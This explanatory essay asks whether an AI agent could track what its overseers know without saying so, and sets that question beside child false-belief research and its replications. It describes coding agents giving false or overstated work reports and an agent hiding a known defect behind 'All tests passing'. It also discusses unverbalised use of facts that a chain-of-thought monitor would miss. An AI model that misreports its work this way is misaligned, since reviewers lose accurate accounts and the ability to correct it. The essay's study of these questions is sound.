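# Could an AI Model Its Overseers' Beliefs Without Ever Reporting It?

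## What would it mean for an AI to track its overseers' beliefs in silence?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and use them to predict what those others will do. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s. One puzzle from that work is that young children sometimes look towards the right place while naming the wrong one. Researchers now ask a related question about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. Could a model carry information about what its overseers know or believe, and act on it, without ever mentioning them in what it writes? A model's overseers are any people or programs that test, grade, review or monitor it.

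A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, might tell its reviewer at noon that all tests pass. That afternoon it makes one more change and reruns the tests, and one fails. The log, which lists every command and its output, shows the failure. The reviewer is busy and will read the agent's closing summary but not the log.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each of an agent's steps, so the agent's report often becomes their main account of what happened. Yang and colleagues checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, about 37%. These claims included faulty technical explanations as well as overstated successes. Agents seem to pass off a shortcut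 as finished work much less often. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), fourteen agent set-ups worked in small repositories that each contained a tempting shortcut, and in 12 runs most of the set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done.

Neither figure shows whether an agent had registered anything about its reader. Yang and colleagues open with an agent that announced it had repaired a database and found the fault in its own routine only after the user hit the same errors again. That looks like a plain mistake. A trace in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, is more troubling. The agent had already identified a defect, but it left the file as it was and closed with "All tests passing", which was true of the tests it had run. Still, it might have written that line for any reader.

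### Representing, using and reporting

If the reviewer has not seen the log, the agent might represent this fact without using it, or use it without reporting it.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers of computation. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and the model produces everything it writes from them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that researchers can record, replace and restore any of these activations because the network is a computer program. In the weakest useful sense, the agent represents the reviewer's ignorance if one could tell from its activations alone whether the reviewer has seen the log.

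The standard instrument here is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property off a model's activations. For the reviewer and the log, they would set up many runs that differ only in whether the reviewer has the log open, record the activations, train the classifier to sort one kind of run from the other, and then try it on fresh runs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use a very simple recipe for a different property, whether the model is under evaluation. They take 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the "evaluator" activation from the "user" activation, and averaging over the pairs, gives a direction:

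v = (1/16) Σ (a_user − a_evaluator)

A new text with activation a then gets the score a · v / |v|. The higher the score, the more the activation resembles the "real user" cases rather than the "evaluator" ones.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats probing as correlational, an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. The standard example, described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), is Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, but the probes might have relied on information that the network itself never used. When researchers altered the activations, the network's output changed to match, which showed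 that it did use the information.

The coding agent could fail that kind of check. If its instructions say that the reviewer sees only the summary, that information would probably leave a trace in its activations. But the agent might write the same summary for a reviewer who also has the log open. In that case, it represents the first reviewer's ignorance but doesn't use it.

The agent uses the fact that the reviewer hasn't seen the log if its summary would have been different had she seen it, and if the difference runs through the agent's representation of what she has seen. Researchers can test the first condition by rewriting the instructions so that the reviewer does read the log. They can test the second with steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it works and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues scale the direction to the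 typical size of the model's activations, then multiply it by a positive or negative strength to push the model one way or the other. If a push towards "the reviewer has read the log" brings the failed test back into the summary, with the instructions unchanged, the agent was very probably using the fact. The push has to be moderate, because at some strengths one of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty responses, and an agent in that state would also leave things out of a summary.

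Philosophers often build use into the meaning of "represent". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria: a pattern of activations must bear information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Machine learning researchers use the word much more loosely, and can call any intermediate activation a representation. For a question about silent use, it is clearer to let "represent" mean only that the activations bear information, and to establish use separately. The third criterion is still useful because it suggests a test. Suppose the reviewer has the log open, but we steer the agent into the state that goes with an unread log. If the agent uses that state to decide what to leave out, it should omit a failure that the reviewer can see for herself.

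An AI's use of a model of its overseers' beliefs isn't necessarily sinister. An agent might put a failed test in the first line of its summary because it expects the reviewer not to see it anywhere else.

Reporting a fact means putting it into words. An agent can do this in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action), in the summary itself, or in a reply if somebody asks. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning text for signs of misconduct, depends on the first of these. The agent can leave out the failed test, and it can also leave out the fact that the reviewer has not seen the log. "Silence" about an overseer refers to the second omission. An agent that writes "she won't open the log, so skip the failure" has hidden the failure from the reviewer, but a monitor who reads the reasoning can catch it. If the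 agent instead writes "keep the summary short", and drops the failure only when nobody will open the log, it has used the fact about the reviewer without reporting it anywhere.

The reverse also happens. An agent may note in its reasoning that the reviewer has only the summary, and still list the failed test exactly as it would for anyone.

An experiment in *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) makes it plausible that a fact can affect what a model says and what it does through separate routes. Researchers showed Anthropic's Claude model a passage in Spanish and replaced an internal pattern for "Spanish" with one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The language of a passage is far simpler than a reviewer's state of mind, so the result shows only that such a separation is possible.

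Asking an agent what it had registered changes its input. An agent that reads "Has the reviewer seen the log?" can work out the answer on the spot, even if the matter played no part while it was writing the summary. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, raise this objection to questioning models directly, one of the three common ways of measuring whether they recognise tests. The other two are searching the reasoning for spontaneous remarks and reading the activations.

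### A test, an unread log and a mistaken reviewer

So far, the content has always been that the reviewer has not seen the log. In discussions of what models know about their overseers, people often confuse this content with two others: "this is a test" and "the reviewer wrongly thinks the tests passed".

The belief "this is a test" is about the agent's own situation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether it is being trained, tested or used. One part of this is evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition verbalised if the model says so, and unverbalised if only its internals or behaviour show it. Donnelly and colleagues define unverbalised evaluation awareness more precisely as an internal state that reflects recognition of an evaluation but does not cause the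 model to write anything acknowledging it.

"The reviewer has not seen the log" is about access, meaning what information has reached the overseer, while "The reviewer wrongly thinks the tests passed" attributes a false belief to her. Psychologists study this second kind of attribution with false-belief tasks, in which the participant has to predict what somebody with an outdated or wrong belief will do. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne story, which Hu and colleagues trace to *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves. While she is gone, Anne hides the ball under a basket, and the participant has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. According to *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, three-year-olds say she will look under the basket, where the ball really is, but by five children tend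 to say the box. The reviewer is in Sally's position because she last heard at noon that the tests passed, and things changed while she was away.

Small changes to the case pull the three contents apart.

| Version of the case | This is a test | The reviewer has not seen the log | The reviewer wrongly thinks the tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real job; she has read only the noon note | No | Yes | Yes |
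| Real job; she has not opened the log, but a colleague has told her about the failure | No | Yes | No |
| Real job; she opens the log and sees "exit code 1", not knowing that it marks a failed test | No | No | Yes |
| Staged job; a grader reads and understands every line of the log | Yes | No | No |

Evidence that a model represents whether it is being evaluated is no evidence that it represents what its evaluator believes. The probe of Heidari and colleagues separates "real user" from "AI evaluator", but nothing in its construction ties it to what the evaluator has read, let alone concluded. Behaviour is no better as evidence. An agent that becomes scrupulous whenever a job looks staged may simply have learned to behave that way on staged jobs, without representing what the grader believes.

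It is easy to mistake an agent that tracks what its overseers can see for one that tracks what they believe. Suppose an agent leaves failures out of a log when no one will open it and includthem when someone will. A rule such as "omit what the reader cannot check" would produce this pattern, and that rule refers only to access. Developmental psychologists have debated whether children take a similar shortcut. Fabricius, Gonzales, Pesch and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children pass false-belief tasks without understanding false beliefs. The child reasons that Sally did not see the ball being moved, so she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. With only two hiding places, the wrong one is the place where she left it. Children who reason this way fail when Sally's belief is true,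 because they do not understand that she can still know something after the situation has changed.

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, likewise separate keeping track of what others have witnessed, which comes early, from understanding how others represent it, which children manage only at around four. Their example is Eve, who sees Clark Kent enter a house but does not thereby learn that Superman is inside. The reviewer who sees "exit code 1" is in Eve's position. Language models have also shown a gap between access and belief. In *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), models of that period did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, even when given a full account of which characters had perceived what.

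The version with the talkative colleague can help show whether the coding agent tracks the reviewer's belief or only access to the log, provided the agent has seen the colleague's message. If it tracks only access, it will leave the failure out as before. If it tracks her belief, it should treat her as someone who already knows about the failure.

A model can correctly predict what someone will do without tracking their beliefs. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might rightly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. They conclude that matching people's answers is different from matching the computation behind those answers, and that a test of theory of mind should target the computation.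 Similarly, a coding agent may write that the tests pass merely because summaries of software work very often end that way.

### The comparison with children

In some experiments, 15-month-old infants seem to expect a person to act on a false belief, while three-year-olds who have to answer in words get the question wrong. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, calls this the puzzle of belief ascription. Attempts to repeat the early findings have had mixed success. Similarly, a model might let an overseer's belief guide what it does without giving any sign of this in what it says.

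The comparison fails in one respect. A child's gaze and speech are both outputs that anyone in the room can observe, while activations are the internal processing that produces every output. They are closer to activity in the child's brain than to the direction of her eyes. The counterpart of a glance at the box would be something the agent does, such as dropping a line from a summary. A probe that detects a representation of the reviewer's ignorance in an agent that never mentions it has therefore not yet found the split that the children seemed to show. That split would also require the agent's behavior to depend on what the reviewer knows or believes.

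## What did children's eyes show that their answers did not?

*Implicit Understanding of Belief* (Clements and Perner, 1994) describes a gap between where children looked and what they answered. The researchers acted out stories with props, including one in which somebody moves some cheese while a character called Sam is asleep. When Sam was about to fetch the cheese, the experimenter said, as if to nobody in particular, "I wonder where he's going to look", and the researchers noted which way the child looked. They also asked the child directly where Sam would go.

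The children were between 29 and 54 months old, and Scott and colleagues (2012) describe a sharp change just before the third birthday, when children began to look at the correct place. From then on, many children looked where Sam believed the cheese was but said he would go where it now was. Since children usually begin to answer correctly at about four, they can look correctly for around a year before they answer correctly. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* reports that correct looking just before age three has been replicated in seven out of seven studies, a better record than the later findings with infants have.

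Clements and Perner took the looks as a sign of implicit understanding. The three-year-olds meet the usual criterion for implicit knowledge, which is that an indirect test reveals it and a direct question does not. But calling their knowledge implicit explains very little, because a child who looks one way and answers the other might be torn between two ideas and aware of both.

### Were the children merely unsure?

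Garnham, who had published the 1994 study under the name Clements, returned to this possibility with Perner in *Actions really do speak louder than words* (Garnham and Perner, 2001). They considered three ways the children might have had only ordinary explicit knowledge. The children might have lacked confidence in the right answer because the idea was new to them. They might have misunderstood the question. Or they might have had two thoughts in quick succession, first the new idea that Sam will go where he thinks the cheese is, and then the familiar one that he will go where it really is. In that case, the child would glance according to the first thought and answer according to the second.

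*Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* explains how the experiment was scored. The children responded to two stories, one in which the character was mistaken and one in which he was not, by looking, by moving a mat to one of two boxes, and by speaking. A child who understands the character's belief should choose the empty box in the first story and the full box in the second. The reverse pattern served as an estimate of random responding. Children produced the expected pattern more often than the reverse when they looked and when they moved the mat, but not when they spoke.

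The mat results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the 47 children, 24 moved the mat to the full box in both stories, so about half acted on where the object was, regardless of what the character believed.

Garnham and Perner found little support for two of the three explanations, low confidence and a misread question. Some of their results fitted the third, two successive thoughts, but the overall pattern did not. The pattern much more closely resembled findings on implicit visual perception, in which people lack conscious awareness.

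A second experiment from the same year measured children's confidence directly. Ruffman and colleagues (2001), in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, let three- to five-year-olds bet counters on where a story character would go. Suppose a child says Sam will go to the new place but looks at the old one. If she is at all conscious of the idea behind her glance, she has two places in mind and should bet modestly on the one she named; otherwise, she has no reason to bet cautiously.

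The children bet very heavily on the place they had named. Small children may just enjoy putting down a lot of counters, in which case a large bet would not show how sure they are. Ruffman and colleagues therefore added several conditions to test whether doubt changed the children's bets, and found that even slight uncertainty did. They concluded that the children were not aware of the knowledge their gaze conveyed. On their account, a child first has implicit knowledge of false belief, then an explicit understanding held with low confidence, and finally a full understanding.

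The heavy bets are the best evidence that the children were not holding back something they knew, and one could apply the same logic to a language model. But a bet measures only how sure the child is of her spoken answer, and she could be sure for several reasons. She might take "Where will Sam go?" to mean "Where is the cheese?" and bet heavily because she saw where the cheese went, though Garnham and Perner's results count against that reading. Or she might work out Sam's belief correctly at an early stage, have her own view override it before she answers, and be just as certain. So the heavy bets rule out a conscious hunch, but they don't show what sort of knowledge guides her glance.

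Everyone has some knowledge that is unavailable to them in this way. Rakoczy, in *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind*, gives the example of voice onset time, a delay of some tens of milliseconds that distinguishes one speech sound from another. A listener's hearing must track the delay for her to tell the sounds apart, but she can't reason about it or plan with it, and most people have never heard of it. Rakoczy describes such cases using an old distinction between information *in* a system and information *to* the system. On Ruffman's reading, the information about Sam's mistake was in the three-year-old but not yet available to her.

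### A test without words

Clements and Perner had found that children younger than 2 years and 11 months did not look to the right place. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, suspected that the wording was causing trouble. Even the murmured prompt contained the word "where", which might make a small child think of the missing object and look towards it. This would explain why the two-year-olds failed, but it explains less well why the three-year-olds, who heard the same prompt, looked the right way and then gave the wrong answer.

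Southgate and colleagues removed all language from the test. Each child sat on a parent's lap and watched short films on a screen with a built-in eye tracker. In the films, an actor sat behind a panel with two windows, and a closed box stood in front of each window.

The first two films taught the child what to expect. A puppet bear put a ball in the left-hand box while the actor watched. Both windows lit up, a chime sounded, and 1.75 seconds later the actor reached through the left-hand window and took the ball out of the box. The second film was the same except that the bear used the right-hand box. A child who had learned the pattern would look at the right-hand window before the actor's hand appeared, and the researchers kept only the children who did.

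In the test film, the actor came to hold a false belief. There were two versions, with ten children in each.

- In one, the bear put the ball in the left-hand box, changed its mind and moved it to the right-hand box, all while the actor watched. A phone rang behind her and she turned round. The bear then took the ball out of the right-hand box and carried it away. She should now think that the ball was on the right.
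- In the other, the phone rang as soon as the bear had put the ball in the left-hand box. While the actor's back was turned, the bear moved the ball to the right-hand box, then took it out again and left with it. She should still think that the ball was on the left.

The phone stopped, the actor turned back, and the windows lit up. Of the 20 children, all about 25 months old, 17 looked first at the window that matched her belief, nine out of ten in the first version and eight out of ten in the second. If the children had looked at random, a split this uneven would come up about three times in a thousand. In the 1.75 seconds after the windows lit up, they spent an average of 956 milliseconds looking at the correct window and 496 at the other.

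Much of the design rules out simpler ways of getting the right answer. The correct side differs between the two versions, so a child could not succeed in both by always looking where the ball had first been, where it had last been, or where the bear had last done something. The actor wore a visor to hide her eyes and kept her head centred, and ten adults who saw only the last moments of the film could not guess which window she would open. Removing the ball meant that a child could not look at a box merely because the ball was in it. Southgate and colleagues also argued that, with both boxes empty, a child who thought only that the actor didn't know where the ball was would have no reason to prefer either window, but this argument is disputed.

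The researchers tested 36 children and excluded 16, leaving a small sample of 20. Eleven of those excluded had not looked at the correct window during the second training film, so the result describes only children who had already anticipated the actor correctly once. The researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker for another child. The remaining four looked away at the crucial moment of the test film or looked at neither window. If we count those four as wrong, which is harsh, 17 out of 24 succeeded, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about six times in a hundred. Each child saw only one test film.

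Southgate and colleagues never asked these children where the actor would look. They knew from many other studies that two-year-olds fail when asked, and inferred a split between looking and answering by comparing this group's eye movements with other children's answers. Clements and Perner, Garnham and Perner, and Ruffman and colleagues took both measures from the same children, so their older, less elegant experiments are better evidence for the split.

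### Three explanations

By the time of the two-windows experiment, the debate had shifted to infants. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who saw a slice of watermelon go into a green box but did not see it move to a yellow one. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the watermelon was, as if they had expected her to reach into the green one. Any explanation of the three-year-olds' wrong answers now also had to be consistent with this result.

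One explanation is that the three-year-old understands false beliefs but fails because answering is hard. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) and the psychologist Alan Leslie are its best-known defenders. To answer, a child has to follow the question, put together a reply, and set aside her own knowledge of where the cheese is. Looking requires much less of this. Rakoczy calls it an "expression account" because, on this view, the child already has the understanding and develops the ability to express it between one and four.

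If this account is right, younger children should answer correctly when researchers make answering easier. There is some evidence that they do. *How Does Children's Theory of Mind Become Explicit?*, by Sodian, Kristen-Antonow and Kloo, cites a 2016 study by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which children of two and a half passed a traditional false-belief task after the researchers had reduced its demands.

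Leslie's version of the account also explains what goes wrong in the three-year-old's head. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes it this way: the mind generates several candidate beliefs for the other person, and a selection process picks the child's own belief by default unless it has enough power to suppress that default. This fits the betting study, because a child whose selection process had picked the wrong belief would not doubt it. But the same paper also found this default in anticipatory gaze during tasks without words. If the bias towards one's own belief appears even when nobody has asked anything, the demands of answering cannot be its only cause.

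Apperly and Butterfill, in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), proposed instead that people track others' beliefs in two ways. One is fast and needs little attention or memory, but it is limited in what it can handle. The other can handle any belief the person herself could entertain, but it is slow and effortful, and it develops over years along with language and self-control. The fast system would guide the three-year-old's eyes, while her answer has to come from the slow one, which isn't ready yet.

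Apperly and Butterfill use number as their model. Infants of 14 months who see one, two or three objects go into a box tend to search for that many, but when they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults judging at a glance, without counting, are also precise only up to three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call this a signature limit. It seems arbitrary and has nothing to do with how clever the person is. Finding the same limit in infants and adults suggests that both use the same system. Counting removes the limit, but children need years to learn to count, and adults who can count still have the older system.

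The equivalent for beliefs would be a simple record that ties a person to an object and a place. Apperly and Butterfill call this record a registration. *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking* (Lages and Scheel, 2016) explains that it lasts until the person comes across the object somewhere else. Sam's registration links him to the cheese and its old place, and it does not change while he sleeps. That is enough to send the child's eyes to the right spot, although the child has not represented Sam as believing anything in the full sense. A registration does not include *how* a person sees an object, so the fast system should fail whenever that matters, as in the case of Eve and Clark Kent.

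Adults seem to track what other people can see without trying. In an experiment that Apperly and Butterfill describe, adults had to say how many objects they could see in a scene that also contained a computer-generated figure. They were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, and this continued over a block of 52 trials in which the figure's view never mattered. The evidence on the fast system's limits is less clear. Lages and Scheel had 45 adults watch a card game in which one player secretly chose a suit to collect and the other had to work out which. Predicting the second player's move required tracking that player's belief about the first player's goal, which a system built on registrations should not be able to do. Yet a hidden camera recorded the viewers' first glances as they waited for the move, and these showed signs of following the second player's belief.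 The fast system's limits may lie somewhere else, or an adult's first glance may not come purely from that system.

In 2005, Perner and Ruffman gave an explanation that doesn't require children to understand beliefs. Children spend a lot of time watching people, and they could learn the rule that "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them". This rule gives the right answer for Sam, the watermelon, and both versions of the film with the two windows. Ruffman (1999), in *Applying the implicit-explicit distinction to development in children*, had already discussed the idea that implicit knowledge is based on exposure to regularities in the world, which would help explain why a child can act on such knowledge before she can put it into words.

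Southgate and colleagues admitted that this explanation could account for their results. They thought it unlikely because two-year-olds also lie, pretend, and gesture more towards a toy if their parent was out of the room when it was put away, and explaining all of that would take a great many rules. Perner and Ruffman could reply that one rule is still simpler than a concept of belief. Apperly and Butterfill observe that both sides claim to have the simpler theory, and they doubt that simplicity will settle the dispute.

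A better way to settle it is to find a case where the rule and the belief predict different behavior. Suppose the caller on the phone tells the actor that the bear has taken the ball away. The actor last saw the ball in the left-hand box, so a child who relies on the rule should still look to the left, while a child who tracks her belief should not. This is the same test as the one with the reviewer's talkative colleague. When Apperly and Butterfill were writing, researchers knew little about whether infants understand that people also get beliefs from being told things or from working them out.

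The three explanations also differ on how a child's looking should relate to that child's answers. If a single understanding produces both, children who look correctly early should also tend to answer correctly early. If two systems produce them, the link could be weak. If spoken answers need a system that depends on language and self-control, those abilities should correlate with correct answers but not with correct looking.

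Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit and explicit false belief development in preschool children*, gave three- and four-year-olds false-belief tasks that measured either where they looked or what they said. *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* describes a looking task of this sort, in which a cartoon-like animal follows a mouse through a forked tunnel to one of two boxes, and the mouse slips away while the animal is gone. In the 2017 study, both age groups looked where the animal should wrongly expect the mouse to be, but only the four-year-olds passed the spoken tasks. Scores on the two kinds of task did not correlate. Scores on the spoken tasks correlated with grammar and with executive functions, the abilities that let a child hold back an impulse and keep a rule in mind, while scores on the looking task correlated with neither.

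A missing correlation is, on its own, weak evidence for two systems. Looking measures are noisy, and two noisy measures of the same ability can easily fail to correlate. Other studies have found a link. Sodian and colleagues report that a 2010 study by Low found one in preschoolers. In their own long-running study, children who looked correctly at 18 months did better on spoken false-belief tasks between ages four and six, whatever their verbal intelligence. No other long-term study had found the same when they wrote.

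The finding about self-control is better supported, because all three projects found that executive functions correlate with performance on the spoken tasks but not with looking. Defenders of the view that children's understanding is masked can accept this, since they think a child needs self-control to answer. Sodian and colleagues think such a sharp division may fit a moderate version of the two-systems account better, although their own data suggest continuity between looking and answering.

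## Do the gaze findings hold up, and do they show an understanding of belief?

All the theories about why children look one way and answer another assume that their looks follow other people's beliefs. This assumption could be wrong in two ways. Other laboratories might repeat the experiments and get different results, which would make the findings unreliable. Or they might get the same results but discover that children don't need to think about beliefs to produce them, which would mean that psychologists had misinterpreted reliable findings.

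### Repeating the experiment with the two windows

Children of almost three look where the mistaken Sam will go. This is the oldest gaze finding and it has held up well, but its extension to two-year-olds, based on the film with the two windows, has not.

In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) tried twice to repeat the original study with children. They filmed their own versions and showed them to 48 two- and three-year-olds, then ran a stricter repeat with 78 children of about 25 months and 115 adults. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) stayed closer to the original. Their team, which included Southgate and Csibra, showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, changing only the ringing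 phone to a bell. Both teams kept the original rule of counting only participants who had looked at the correct window in training.

| Experiment | Tested | Counted | Looked first at the window matching the actor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, two-year-olds | 36 | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, two- and three-year-olds | 48 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, two-year-olds | 78 | 17 | 6 (35%) |
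| Schuwerk and colleagues, adults | 115 | 54 | 36 (67%) |
| Kampis and colleagues, two-year-olds | 160 | 49 | 22 (45%) |

In the three repeats with children, 35 of 86 looked first at the correct window, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Only the adults did better than chance.

Schuwerk and colleagues planned to include at least 50 two-year-olds in their analysis. They stopped early because they had to exclude 78% of the children they tested, and would have needed to test about 230 to reach 50. They had also made the light and chime last two seconds instead of one, which might have made the actor's reach harder to anticipate. Kampis and colleagues used the original films, which kept the original timing, and still did not find the effect. They also discovered that the actor's reach came 2.75 seconds after the start of the chime, not 1.75 seconds as the 2007 paper had stated.

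The training film was a bigger problem. Of the 90 children in Copenhagen and Budapest who paid attention throughout, only 49 looked at the correct window in training, about as many as expected if they weren't predicting anything. In the 2007 study, 20 of 31 children passed this step, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The original researchers may therefore have selected children who looked the right way by luck.

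Kampis and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the 2007 result as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They were equally firm that their own result does not show that two-year-olds fail to do so. If a child does not anticipate even a simple reach for a ball, we cannot tell from her gaze whether she understands mistakes.

### Looking where the object was last

The film's two versions have fared differently. In the "seen-move" version, the actor misses only the ball's removal, so she believes the ball is still where it last was, and a child could look there without considering her at all. In the "missed-move" version, she also misses the transfer, so a child who only follows the ball will look at the wrong window.

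The psychologist Louisa Kulke and colleagues ran several replications in 2018. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* reports that one set reproduced the seen-move result in every age group but the missed-move result only in young adults. The paper maintains that anticipatory looking is a reliable measure in adults, even if it isn't in infants.

The clearest evidence that children follow the object comes from the forked-tunnel task, in which an animal looks for a mouse. Children in the 2017 study averaged only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, gave the task to 185 children at 27, 36 and 52 months, although many missed at least one session. Each child watched up to twelve test films per session. They averaged 51%, 50% and 50% at the three ages.

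Those averages combine two opposite results. On seen-move films the children scored 60%, 57% and 55% at the three ages, and on missed-move films 42%, 43% and 45%. They looked longest at where they had last seen the mouse go, whether or not the animal had seen it go there. They scored about 70% in training, so they did anticipate the animal's actions, which makes their failure more informative than that of the children in Copenhagen and Budapest.

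Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate have defended the early-competence view against results like these, arguing that the missed-move version is harder because the child has to remember the first hiding place through a further event. They also point out that children who simply followed the object should do well in training and score below chance on missed-move films, and that children in several failed replications did neither. Kaltefleiter and colleagues, however, found both good training performance and below-chance scores on missed-move films. Memory may still be part of the problem, but scores on those films did not improve significantly between 27 and 52 months, when memory improves a great deal. At 52 months, children with higher seen-move scores also tended to do better on spoken false-belief questions, which favours the early-competence view, though the correlation was a modest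 0.29.

Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, tested the object-following explanation with another film, in which the actor watches everything, including the removal of the ball. She knows both boxes are empty, so a viewer who tracks her belief has no reason to prefer either window. In their first two studies, with 75 adults and 75 children of about five, viewers nevertheless looked longer at the window by the last box. A third study, with 75 adults and an animated version, found no preference. Object-following doesn't explain all of their results either, because adults in the first study followed the actor's belief in the missed-move film but not in the easier one.

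The films may have been dull. In *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) replaced the ball with chocolate and ran two studies of 125 adults each. Looking times matched the actor's belief only in the seen-move version of one study. Adults can easily work out where a mistaken person will search, so a gaze test they fail is a poor measure of who understands false beliefs.

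### What chance performance does to a claimed split

Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, followed children from infancy to age four or five. At the later age, the children did a gaze task, in which a distracted woman doesn't see a car leave the scene, and two spoken false-belief tasks. Their scores on the gaze task did not correlate with their scores on the spoken tasks. The researchers described this as a dissociation, as the two-systems theory would predict.

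But the 45 children whose looking times counted were at chance as a group, which suggests a very noisy measure. A standard formula shows how far noise can hide a link between two tests:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between children. Suppose the spoken tasks have a reliability of 0.7 and the gaze task only 0.1. Even if the true correlation were perfect, researchers would expect to observe about 0.26, which is too small to reach statistical significance with 44 children.

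Chance performance could still reflect real differences between children, if half looked reliably at the right door and half reliably at the wrong one. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues thought the scores varied enough between children to look for correlations, though they urge caution about their null results. But the two ways of scoring the same few seconds of eye movement, first look and total looking time, correlated at only 0.07. First looks were worse than chance, with 8 out of 36 going to the correct door.

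### Mistaken, or merely ignorant?

The older experiments, with props and a live experimenter, replicate better. But in most of them the researchers compared a character who had seen everything with one who had not seen the object being moved. Those characters differ both in what they believe and in whether they know where the object is. A child might use a much simpler rule: someone who did not see the move does not know where the object is, and there is no telling what she will do.

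Barone and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, which tested 50 children of about three and 31 of about four. A toy bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box. An experimenter put food in one box, and a puppet called Tom moved it to the other. When the bear said she was coming down, the child had to catch her by holding a sieve under the correct slide. The researchers added a condition in which the bear didn't see the food being put in the first box or moved to the second, so she had no belief about where it was.

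| What the bear saw | Expected if children track belief | Expected from "did not see, so does not know" | First looks to the full box | Sieve under the slide to the full box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The placing and the move | Full box | Full box | 77% | 79% |
| Only the placing | Empty box | No preference | 43% | 46% |
| Neither | No preference | No preference | 51% | 65% |

When the bear knew where the food was, the children looked at the full box. When she was mistaken, their first looks were statistically no different from guessing, or from their first looks when she knew nothing. If their looks had reflected the mistaken bear's belief, they should have gone to the empty box, where she thought the food was. Children should also have hesitated more over the ignorant bear, because she had no particular place in mind and nobody could predict her choice. But they showed no reliable difference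 in how long they took to place the sieve, or in how often they changed their minds or switched their gaze between the slides.

The children's looks fit the simple rule better than they fit belief tracking. Fabricius and colleagues describe a stronger rule, that a person who doesn't know will get it wrong. The looks don't fit that rule, because a child following it should have expected both the mistaken bear and the ignorant bear at the empty box.

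The best evidence against the simple rule is where children put the sieve. They put it under the slide to the full box 65% of the time for the ignorant bear but only 46% of the time for the mistaken one, a statistically significant difference. If 65% is the rate when children have no idea where the bear will go, something about the mistaken bear moved them towards the empty box. Barone and colleagues suggest that children who must choose without a correct answer go for the box with food in it. That would explain the 65%, but not the lower rate for the mistaken bear.

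Two other weaknesses limit the conclusion. The ignorant bear was just behind the scenes and might have heard the food being moved. And with 81 children, the 8-point gap in first looks is compatible with a true gap of zero or of 20 points. Once the researchers allowed for age, they found no link between passing the spoken false-belief test and doing well with the bear. This counts against the possibility that some children understood beliefs perfectly and others not at all, so that their looks cancelled out.

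Barone's results also differ from those of the older experiments. Her children were at chance, whereas most of the young three-year-olds in 1994 looked at the wrong place, the one Sam had in mind. Ignorance alone would not produce that majority. Either an understanding of belief or the rule that people look for things where they last saw them would produce it, so the bear experiment does not settle which the 1994 children were using.

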